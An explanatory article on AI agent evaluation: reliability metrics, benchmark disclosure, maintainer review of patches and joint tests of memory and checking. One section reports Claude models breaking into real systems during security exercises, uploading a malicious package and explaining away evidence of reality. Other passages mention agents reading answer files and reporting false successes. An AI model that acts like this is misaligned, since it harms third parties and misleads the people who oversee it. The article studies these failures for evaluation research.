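pass@k suits work where someone can check several attempts and keep a good one, such as code with reliable tests. The airline can't issue four refunds and keep the best, so pass^k is closer to what it needs. It can also work around the steady agent's failures by sending group bookings to staff, but the erratic agent could fail on any request. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, accordingly treat variation between runs as a signal.

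On average, raising an agent's observed success rate to the power k overestimates pass^k, the chance that k runs all succeed. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, this method estimates pass^4 as 80% to the fourth power, or 41%. The standard estimate is the share of possible groups of four runs in which every run succeeded. Here that is one group out of five, or 20%.

### Twelve measures of reliability

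*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University (2026), treats reliability as more than repeated success. It draws on aviation, nuclear power and car engineering to divide reliability into four dimensions with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Metrics | How the researchers measured them |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome, mix of actions, order of actions, resources used | Five runs of each task |
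| Robustness | Tool faults, changed data formats, reworded requests | Success under the change, divided by ordinary success |
| Predictability | Calibration, discrimination, Brier score | The agent's confidence in its work, compared with the outcome |
| Safety | Compliance with rules, severity of violations | An LLM judge reading the trajectory |

The study covered 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. It used 165 GAIA questions and 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 airline tasks with known errors. The strongest current models came out too late for the study.

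If *p̂* is the share of a task's runs that succeeded, outcome consistency is (2p̂ − 1)². This equals 1 when all the runs agree and 0 when they split evenly. Over many runs, the steady agent would score 1 and the erratic agent 0.16. The steady agent would score 1 even on requests it always fails, because the metric is meant to be separate from accuracy. With only five runs, the metric also overstates consistency on average. An agent that succeeded or failed by coin toss would average 0.2.

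The February version of the paper mistakenly gave a zero to every task with mixed results. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* explains the correction, which outside readers prompted, and lists newer results. The table averages the tracker's current figures for the six most accurate and the six least accurate agents.

| Measure | Six most accurate | Six least accurate |
|---|---|---|
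| Accuracy | 75% | 36% |
| Overall reliability | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Robustness to reworded requests | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| Calibration | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| Discrimination | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Compliance with rules | 0.97 | 0.86 |

Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents' reliability improved much less than their accuracy over two years. They found moderate reliability gains on τ-bench, but on GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. In *New Paper*, a post in the AI as Normal Technology newsletter, the researchers call their findings tentative. They suggest that the slower gains in reliability may help explain why agents have had only gradual economic effects despite their high benchmark scores.

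The comparison with accuracy is weaker than it looks because the two scales leave different amounts of room for improvement. The least accurate agent succeeds 16.7% of the time but has an outcome consistency of 0.80, since it mostly fails the same tasks every time. Many weak agents already had close to the maximum robustness score. An overall reliability score that starts at 0.69 can't rise as far as an accuracy score that starts at 17%. The separate metrics are more informative because they show which kinds of reliability improved.

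The Princeton team tested tool faults by injecting timeouts, error messages and similar failures, then measuring whether agents still completed their tasks. An agent that simply repeats a failed call would probably do well on that test, even though repeating a payment call can result in a customer being paid twice. This may explain why the tool-fault scores are high despite the duplicate payments in Limbo.

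### Knowing the average but not the failures

*Calibration* measures whether an agent's confidence matches its success rate. If it reports 80% confidence on a group of tasks, it should succeed on 80% of them. *Discrimination* measures whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. The researchers measure discrimination with AUROC, the statistic Advani used for LLM judges.

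Suppose two agents each handle ten refunds and complete eight.

| Reported confidence | Calibration | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|
| 80% for all ten | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 55% for the eight successes, 45% for the two failures | 0.55 | 1.00 |

The agent in the first row accurately estimates how often it fails, but its percentages don't show which refunds will fail. The other agent's percentages are far too low, but staff who checked the two refunds it was least confident about would find both failures.

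Calibration can also improve without any change in an agent's judgment. If an agent always reports 90% confidence and its accuracy rises from 40% to 80%, its calibration score rises from 0.5 to 0.9, but its confidence still doesn't distinguish its successes from its failures. This may partly explain why calibration improved much more than discrimination in Princeton's data.

The most accurate agent on the tracker succeeds 80% of the time. Its calibration is 0.80, but its discrimination is 0.54, barely better than chance. It scores 0.81 on the Brier measure, which is 1 minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome. If it had reported 80% confidence every time, it would have scored 0.84. A user would therefore do slightly better relying on its average success rate than on its confidence in each task.

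Poor discrimination matters most when nobody reviews the agent's work. As Rabanser and colleagues point out, an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful to someone who checks its output but unacceptable when it acts alone.

### What else moves a score

Chance has a large effect on scores from small benchmarks. If an agent scores 70% on one run of each of the 26 airline tasks, the margin of error is about 18 percentage points in either direction. For the same score on GAIA's 165 questions, the margin is about seven points. These figures hold only if the tasks are a random sample of the work that matters.

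Running each airline task five times reduces the erratic agent's margin to about eight points but leaves the steady agent's at 18. Repeating a task adds nothing if the result is always the same, so reducing the steady agent's margin requires more tasks. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) recommends estimating how much of the variation comes from the agents, from the tasks, and from particular agents suiting particular tasks. Without these estimates, an agent may seem better overall only because the benchmark contains more of the tasks it is good at.

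The harness can raise or lower an agent's score. While correcting their GAIA set-up, the Princeton researchers found that a missing software component had made the agent fail every task with an Excel file. They also found that the agent could open a file containing the correct answers, or look them up on websites that host the benchmark. In RUIBench's robot tasks, changing only the commands available to the agent raised the success rate from 45% to 81%.

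A benchmark score also depends on the budget. If the erratic agent had four attempts and a perfect checker to choose among them, it would score 99% instead of 70%, but cost roughly four times as much to run. A reader who saw only the 99% could think the agent itself was better.

#### What benchmark papers disclose

Such differences are often impossible to trace afterwards. In *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) began with two reports whose SWE-bench Verified scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they still couldn't tell whether the scores were comparable.

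They then audited the papers that introduced eight agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench, WebArena, OSWorld and GAIA, and four older non-agent benchmarks, such as MMLU. They scored each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 on how fully it disclosed five kinds of information.

| Information | Agent benchmarks | Older tests |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark version, tasks used and grader | 0.56 | 1.00 |
| Harness, tools, stopping rule and software environment | 0.44 | – |
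| Model settings and number of attempts | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Cost | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Types and counts of failures | 0.31 | 0.62 |
| Average | 0.38 | 0.66 |

No agent paper reported what it cost to run the models, and none fully specified its harness. The software environment was usually the part left unclear. Papers often named a version that its maintainers could later replace under the same name, so someone repeating the test might unknowingly use different software.

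A single auditor assigned the scores in one pass, and Moghadasi and Ghaderi acknowledge that another auditor could reasonably change several. For OSWorld and MLE-bench, the auditor had only the abstract and the public code repository. The cost scores also seem inconsistent. MBPP, one of the older tests, got full marks for disclosing the computing power used in training, while SWE-bench got zero even though it disclosed this for one model.

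The harness category raises the agent papers' average, which would fall from 0.38 to 0.36 without it. Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the category lowers the average, but the low scores for cost and failure counts account for more of the gap.

The audit measures how much the papers disclose, not the quality of their experiments. It found omissions but no false statements. It covers only the original benchmark papers, so it doesn't show how well recent reports describe their runs. Its most practical proposal is for the harness to automatically save its version, settings, task list and costs with every result.

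### Would anyone accept the work?

An accurate, repeatable score can still describe work that nobody wants. METR tested this in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) by asking four maintainers, the people who decide which changes enter a software project, to review 296 patches by AI agents. The patches came from five models, ranging from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers worked on three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified and did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

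Maintainers don't always agree with one another or with past decisions, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these. METR divided the agents' approval rates by 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches approved would receive an adjusted score of 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers' approval rate was on average 24 percentage points below the success rate from automatic tests. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. They rejected some for poor style or for not following the project's conventions. Others broke code elsewhere or didn't properly solve the original problem.

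The size of the gap is less certain than its existence. The baseline comes from only 47 human-written patches, so its true value could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. In the example, the adjusted score of 50% could then be anywhere from 43% to 63%. METR did not include this uncertainty in its margins of error. The maintainers also reviewed old problems without their usual automatic checks.

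The agents had one attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after feedback, so METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what agents can do. Newer models may also write more acceptable code. But the study shows that a 60% score on SWE-bench Verified does not mean an agent can finish 60% of such jobs unaided. The same doubt applies to METR's time horizon.

Automatic tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that developers write tests to validate one particular change, so the tests may reject other valid solutions. This was uncommon in METR's sample, where maintainers reviewed failed patches for 27 problems and found a valid patch for only one of them.

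#### Good engineering, rejected research

The gap may be wider for work that no program can score. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers' findings were not yet public, so the agents could not look up the answers. The researchers who had written those papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would a conference submission.

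Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each question, $3,000 to spend on model use, and additional computing for experiments. It completed all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both of its papers, scoring them 2 out of 6 and 1 out of 6. They criticised the choice of data and experiments, and found that the conclusions did not follow from the evidence.

The agents proposed directions much like those of the original researchers. They then tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as findings. Both abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours and left more than half of their budget for model use unspent.

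The agents checked their work by seeking dozens of reviews from AI tools. None of the reviews recommended acceptance, and they raised many of the problems that the authors later identified. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats to their existing results.

Two papers are far too few to estimate how often agents can produce publishable research. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Conference decisions are also noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees review the same submissions, each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted.

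The low scores and specific criticisms are still good evidence that these two papers were poor. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex and saw nearly all the same failures, so the first harness is unlikely to be the only cause. They had not yet tested stronger models such as Claude Fable 5.

### When the agent is wrong about being in a test

Test results may also fail to carry over if an agent acts differently when it thinks its surroundings are simulated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. Their task was to attack a fictional target and retrieve a secret piece of text. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

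In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public repository of Python software. Fifteen outside computers installed it, and one leaked login details that the model used to enter a security company's live database.

In July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) treated the events mainly as operational failures, in which the models attacked real systems because they believed them to be simulated. Anthropic revised that explanation in September, after testing whether Mythos 5's actions depended on its stated belief:

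- When separate copies of the model saw each tool reply on its own, they judged 79% of the replies to come from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions.
- Researchers reran the moment when the model committed to the upload, with added signs that the internet was real. The share of reruns in which it acknowledged this possibility rose from about 11% to 88%, but it took actions outside the exercise about as often as before.
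- When a tool reply stated outright that the host was live on the public internet, the model stopped using that route to upload the package. In 22% of these reruns, it looked for a simulated way to upload it instead.

The instructions gave Mythos 5 good reason to believe at first that it was in a simulation, but it should have become less sure as it saw more signs of the real internet. Instead, it tended to explain those signs as features of a very elaborate simulation. At one point it estimated a 5% chance that its target was real. When a researcher asked why it was continuing despite that risk, it lowered the estimate to 1% or 2%. Even a 5% chance of harming a real company would have been a strong reason to stop, since the only benefit was solving an exercise.

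Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company had agreed to take part, so a mistaken belief that the target is simulated doesn't explain every incident. Adding a notice that prohibited access reduced the share of reruns in which the model acted against the target from about 69% to 23%, while further evidence that the company was real made almost no difference. Evaluators therefore need to examine what an agent believes it has permission to do, as well as what it believes about its surroundings.

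Anthropic was investigating its own models and relied heavily on other models to classify their statements. METR has agreed to investigate independently. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other cases of similar severity, but the models probably had no internet access in most of those runs.

In its tests before release, Anthropic had found no warning of behaviour this serious. It has since built simulated exercises that can be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of these runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Whenever the newer models took such an action, they had first stated that their environment was simulated. They were right, so the exercises can't show what these models would do if they said the same on the real internet.

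## Should action, memory and checking be tested together?

Separate tests of action, memory and checking take fewer resources than a joint test and make it easier to see which part failed. But an agent can pass all three and still fail a task that combines them. Similarly, Claude Mythos 5 usually recognised real systems from single tool replies but rarely did so during its exercise.

Armesto and Kolb argue that many agent failures are "failures of coupling", which arise from how abilities work together rather than from any single ability. An agent may write a sensible plan but be unable to recover from a small disturbance. It may find the right document but act on a mistaken idea of the current situation, or pass a check without doing what the user wanted.

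### Why squirrels?

Armesto and Kolb chose squirrels because a single animal has to act under uncertainty, remember for days and allow for onlookers.

In *Acrobatic squirrels learn to leap and land on tree branches without falling*, Hunt, Jinn and colleagues (2021) watched wild fox squirrels leap between artificial branches. A squirrel that moves further out has a shorter leap, but the branch bends more and absorbs more of its push. The squirrels could only partly judge how flexible a branch was, yet flexibility influenced their choice of launch point about six times as much as distance did. On an unusually flexible beam, they misjudged the landing by up to half a body length, but they improved over five attempts and never fell.

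In *Grey squirrels remember the locations of buried nuts*, Jacobs and Liman (1991) had each squirrel bury ten hazelnuts and tested its memory 2, 4 or 12 days later. The squirrels found their own nuts more accurately than nearby ones that others had buried. In *Audience effects on food caching in grey squirrels (Sciurus carolinensis)*, Leaver, Hopewell and colleagues (2007) found that squirrels spaced their nuts farther apart and turned their backs when other squirrels were watching, but not when birds were.

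These studies cover two species, and each mainly tests one ability. They show that squirrels face all three demands, but not that testing the three abilities together would reveal more than testing them separately, and evidence for that has to come from agents.

### The model in four steps

Armesto and Kolb extend the POMDP with a memory and a late verdict. They divide the state at time *t*, S(t), into five parts:

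| Part | Meaning | In the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| x(t) | The agent's physical state, such as a robot's position | None |
| z(t) | Hidden conditions in the environment | Whether the bank will accept the refund |
| m(t) | The agent's memory | The card the customer prefers |
| b(t) | What onlookers could infer | What another person in the chat could learn about the customer |
| e(t) | The task, resources and permissions | The request and the refund limit |

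**1. Form a belief.** The agent bases its belief β on its observations *o* and actions *a* so far:

β(t) = p(S(t) | o(1…t), a(1…t−1))

**2. Choose a course of action.** A planner Π uses the belief to pick a general course *w*, such as "refund this customer". The symbol ~ means that the choice may be random:

w(t) ~ Π(· | β(t))

**3. Retrieve and act.** Q turns the belief and the plan into a memory query *q*, R retrieves a record *r*, and a controller π picks the next action:

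q(t) = Q(β(t), w(t)), r(t) = R(m(t), q(t)), a(t) ~ π(· | β(t), r(t), w(t))

**4. Learn from a late verdict.** After a delay Δ, a verifier V applies its rules η to the trajectory τ and returns a signal *v*. U then updates the memory:

v(t+Δ) = V(τ(t…t+Δ), η), m(t+1) = U(m(t), o(t+1), a(t), v(t+Δ))

Read literally, the last equation makes the memory at the next step depend on a signal that may not arrive for days. A working agent would have to record which action the signal concerns and update its memory when the signal arrives. *MemGuard* (2026) implements a version of this update, using verifier signals to help decide what an agent keeps in memory. Removing that screening lowered success, but less than leaving duplicate, outdated and conflicting records in use did.

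The agent's aim is to minimise the expected total of four costs:

c(task) + λ₁c(latency) + λ₂c(leak) + λ₃c(repair)

These cover poor work, delay, leaked information and fixing late failures, and each λ is a weight. The final verdict must be a pass with probability at least 1 − δ, and computation must stay within a budget B. An agent that fools the verifier also meets the first condition, because that condition concerns only the verdict. The model gives an evaluator a useful list of things to record, but it doesn't predict how strongly the parts interact.

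### Hypotheses and proposed benchmarks

The paper's three main hypotheses concern how to build agents:

- Fast local feedback combined with prediction makes an agent more robust when hidden conditions change.
- Memory organised for later action works better than a flat archive when there are many records or conflicting cues.
- Checks and a model of onlookers reduce silent failures and leaks when they operate during the work and not only at the end.

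Armesto and Kolb add a weaker conjecture that dividing the work between a proposer, an executor, a checker and an adversary reduces shared errors. They propose four families of benchmarks:

| Family | What the evaluator varies | Main measures | What to remove for comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control under hidden conditions | Friction, flexibility, delayed observations | Success, recovery time, repair cost | Fast feedback |
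| Retrieval from thousands of stored events | Number of events, delay, conflicting cues | Precision, speed, confusion between events | The memory's structure |
| Acting while others watch | Who can see, how capable the adversary is | Reward, leaks, verifier misses, correction cost | The model of onlookers, or all checks before the end |
| Divided roles | Checker coverage, shared memory, incentives | Silent failures, shared errors, repair cost | The division of roles |

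They also want evaluators to report the verifier's false positives and false negatives. Their case would be weaker if undivided systems did as well on joint benchmarks without more silent failures, or if structured memory had no advantage once model size and context length were equal. It would also be weaker if dividing roles did not reduce shared errors, or helped only with an unrealistically good checker.

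The value of joint tests depends on whether separate scores already predict the joint score. None of the paper's hypotheses covers this, so these results would not settle it. The first family also concentrates on control and the second on memory, so both are less joint than the argument for them suggests.

### One comparison in which several things changed

The paper's only evidence from AI agents comes from Chiron, the two researchers' own software-delivery system. On three projects, they compared isolated agents with a set-up that added a structured memory and a review of each change. Total project time fell from 28.6 to 9.3 weeks. Issues at final validation fell from 8.63 to 2.09 per 100 tasks, with about 4.29 present before review.

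Armesto and Kolb treat the drop from 8.63 to 4.29 as the closest available estimate of what memory contributed. But the new set-up also changed how agents documented, tested and validated their work, and the 4.29 comes from approximate counts at an earlier stage. The drop from 4.29 to 2.09 came after human engineers reviewed the work with a specialised review agent, so it isn't evidence that agents can check themselves. Separating the effects of memory and review would require projects that use each without the other.

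### The case for separate tests

The simplest argument against testing action, memory and checking together is cost. Song and colleagues chose 100 cheap questions that identified the better of two models on an agent benchmark 84% of the time on average. Running a random sample of the agent tasks cost roughly 100 times as much for equally good predictions.

A joint test can also lead evaluators to blame the wrong ability. In *Beyond End-to-End Success*, Shao, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to find a value, complete 2 to 20 other steps and then use the value. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed 10 of 15 runs, and in nine of those failures it never found the value. An evaluator who saw only the success rate could mistake these failures for poor memory.

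To test the cause, Shao and colleagues ran the agent in matched pairs, giving it a hint about how to reach the right service in one run and an equally long message with no useful information in the other. Across 87 pairs, the agent found the value in 95% of runs with the hint and 66% without it. With Gemini 3.7 Flash, the same hint had the opposite effect, so an explanation of one model's failures may not apply to its successor. Separate tests are also easier to repeat because less can break. In this study, faults in the test software ended seven of 276 runs.

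*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) provides the best evidence that the effects of separate abilities simply add up. It tested all 32 combinations of five agent components, including memory, tool use and self-evaluation. A formula that added each component's separate effect explained 87% of the variation in combinations left out of the fit. Including interactions between pairs reduced this to 75%, but the longer formula had 16 parameters for 32 results, so it may have fitted noise and missed real interactions. Adding self-evaluation to tool use also lowered a small model's score but raised a larger model's. The tasks were questions with at most four reasoning steps, and nothing the agent did had lasting effects.

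### When good parts fail together

*Diagnosing Semantic Handoff Failures in Agent-Orchestrated Vision-Language-Action Skill Composition* (Rui, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) tested a simulated household robot on skills such as picking up an object or opening a door. The skills succeeded in 90 of 104 attempts (87%) from clean starting positions. When the robot had to chain the same skills into whole tasks, it completed only 19.5% of the planned steps on average.

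Some of this drop is expected because one failed step can prevent later ones. If every step succeeded 87% of the time and the robot stopped at its first failure, it would complete about 45% of the steps in these plans. The robot could retry, so it should have done better than that. Much of the remaining gap probably arises when one skill leaves the robot where the next can't start. For example, it may stop where it can see a can but not reach it. The comparison is rough, because the two tests used different success criteria and some skills had only six or seven attempts.

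*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes the same pattern in software, where agents that make most individual tool calls correctly often fail the whole task. One compromise is to set a joint task and score each stage within it. *WorldMemArena* (2026) does this by scoring how agents write, maintain, retrieve and use memory. In MemoryArena, He and colleagues left this analysis to future work.

### Removing memory and checking from a robot

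An *ablation* removes or replaces one part of a system and repeats the test. In *ReflexMem*, Zhong, Lai and colleagues (2026) did this with a memory system for robots. In one task, a robot has to scoop beans as many times as a lamp blinked, but the blinking stops before the robot starts scooping. Small programs watch the camera images and record events such as a blink. If the robot was supposed to cause the event, for example by picking up a cube, the system records it only after a verifier confirms it. The memory then determines the robot's next instruction.

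| Test | Condition | Success |
|---|---|---|
| RMBench, 50 runs | Full system | 88.0% |
| | Memory removed | 26.0% |
| RoboMME, 320 runs | Full system | 93.4% |
| | Memory removed | 4.1% |
| RoboMME, 800 runs without added motion routines | Learned verifier | 80.9% |
| | Simulator's true signal | 81.4% |
| | Timer instead of a verifier | 47.0% |
| | Every action recorded as done after the first moves | 11.8% |

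The ablations show that these tasks depend on memory, and that a memory full of unconfirmed events helps little. Using the simulator's true signal added only half a point, so something other than the verifier's mistakes causes most of the remaining failures.

How much each part contributes is much harder to measure. Checking seems to add 34 points compared with using a timer in place of the verifier, and 69 points compared with recording every action as done. Removing memory also removed the record of which step the robot had reached, so the 89-point drop on RoboMME reflects more than the loss of remembered facts. These losses can't be added together, because the verifier works by keeping false events out of memory and much of the two parts' effect therefore overlaps.

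Another complication is that the added motion routines were active in the RoboMME memory ablation but not in the verifier ablation. On five of the 16 tasks, these routines carried out most of the robot's movements. The full system completed all 60 trials on a real robot, but both ablations were run in simulation, with verdicts arriving during the task rather than days later.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an ablation result holds only for the configuration tested. For example, the checking harness in *Gamma* (2026), another robot memory system, added 25.1 points with a 0.8-billion-parameter model but 14.8 with a 9-billion-parameter model.

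### A refund test from start to finish

The following test combines a stored preference, a hidden status and a late confirmation. The harness clears the context window between sessions, so the agent keeps only what it has saved. A simulated clock skips the days between sessions.

1. **Last Monday:** while changing a seat, a customer mentions whether any refund should go to their own card or their employer's.
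2. **This Monday:** the customer asks for a refund of $686. The booking lists the employer's card. The agent requests the refund and receives a reference number and the message "status unknown". A request that arrives will appear in the records within ten minutes, and one that doesn't appear by then never will. The service can't recognise repeats.
3. **Wednesday:** the bank sends a notice that the refund with that reference number was paid or rejected. The notice doesn't name the customer or the right card. After a rejection, the agent has to issue a new refund, which goes through at once.

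The test extends the idea of paired worlds to eight hidden worlds, one for each combination of three facts: whether the right card is the customer's or the employer's, whether the first request arrived or was lost, and whether the bank will pay or reject the refund. This Monday's request, the booking and the first reply look the same in all eight. With 20 customers in each world, there are 160 runs per condition.

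The harness can give three kinds of help: stating the right card in every session, showing whether the request arrived, and delivering the bank's answer on Monday. Giving two of them leaves one difficulty to test separately, and giving none makes the joint test. The evaluator runs all eight combinations of help, plus the usual memory control, which omits last Monday's session. This takes 1,440 runs per agent; running only the three separate tests and the joint test takes 640. Differences between conditions of less than about ten percentage points could be due to chance.

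The verifier is a program that reads the payment ledger a simulated week later. It passes a run only if the ledger shows exactly one refund of $686 to the right card and no other change. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (2026) warns that an agent and its verifier can miss the same failure if they rely on the same observations, so this verifier reads a ledger that the agent can't see. Before the test, the evaluator runs the verifier on correct ledgers and on ledgers with known faults, such as a duplicate refund or a wrong card, and counts its errors. An LLM judge compares the agent's messages with what the agent had seen, and people grade a sample.

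Suppose three agents always behave as follows:

- **Agent A** never saves the preference and always uses the card on the booking.
- **Agent B** uses the right card but treats "status unknown" as success.
- **Agent C** uses the right card and checks the status on Monday. After a rejection, it copies the card from the booking.

They make no other mistakes, and without last Monday's session they all use the card on the booking.

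| Condition | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate test: preference only | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| Separate test: hidden status only | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Separate test: late confirmation only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Joint test** | **50%** | **50%** | **75%** |
| Joint, with the right card stated | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Joint, with the true status shown | 50% | 100% | 75% |
| Joint, with the bank's answer on Monday | 50% | 50% | 100% |
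| All three kinds of help | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Joint, without last Monday's session | 50% | 25% | 50% |

The score sheet for the joint test also records the steps and the costs. Each query costs $2, a missing refund costs $100, and a duplicate refund or one sent to the wrong card costs $200. All three agents claim success at the end of every run.

| Joint test, 160 runs | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
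| Correct final records | 80 | 80 | 120 |
| Right card on Monday | 80 | 160 | 160 |
| Status checked before reporting | 160 | 0 | 160 |
| Rejections handled correctly | 40 of 80 | 40 of 40 | 40 of 80 |
| False successes | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| Average cost per refund | $102 | $50 | $52 |

The separate tests are enough for agents A and B, because they identify the fault and multiplying an agent's three scores gives its joint score of 50%. Agent C gets full marks on every separate test but fails a quarter of the joint runs. Either stating the card or delivering the bank's answer on Monday fixes the problem, which shows that the agent loses track of the preference when the confirmation comes late. Armesto and Kolb describe this kind of failure. Agent C also completes more refunds than B but costs the airline slightly more, because a refund to the wrong card is more expensive than a missing one.

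An evaluator could therefore run the separate tests first and see whether the joint score falls well below the product of the separate scores. For real agents, that product is only a rough prediction, because the same customers may cause failures in several tests. Their results also vary between runs, so estimating pass^k would mean repeating each run. A joint task may be harder simply because it is longer. The condition with all three kinds of help helps check this, because it has the same requests and payments. If an agent also fails there, the combination of memory, hidden status and delay is not the only problem.
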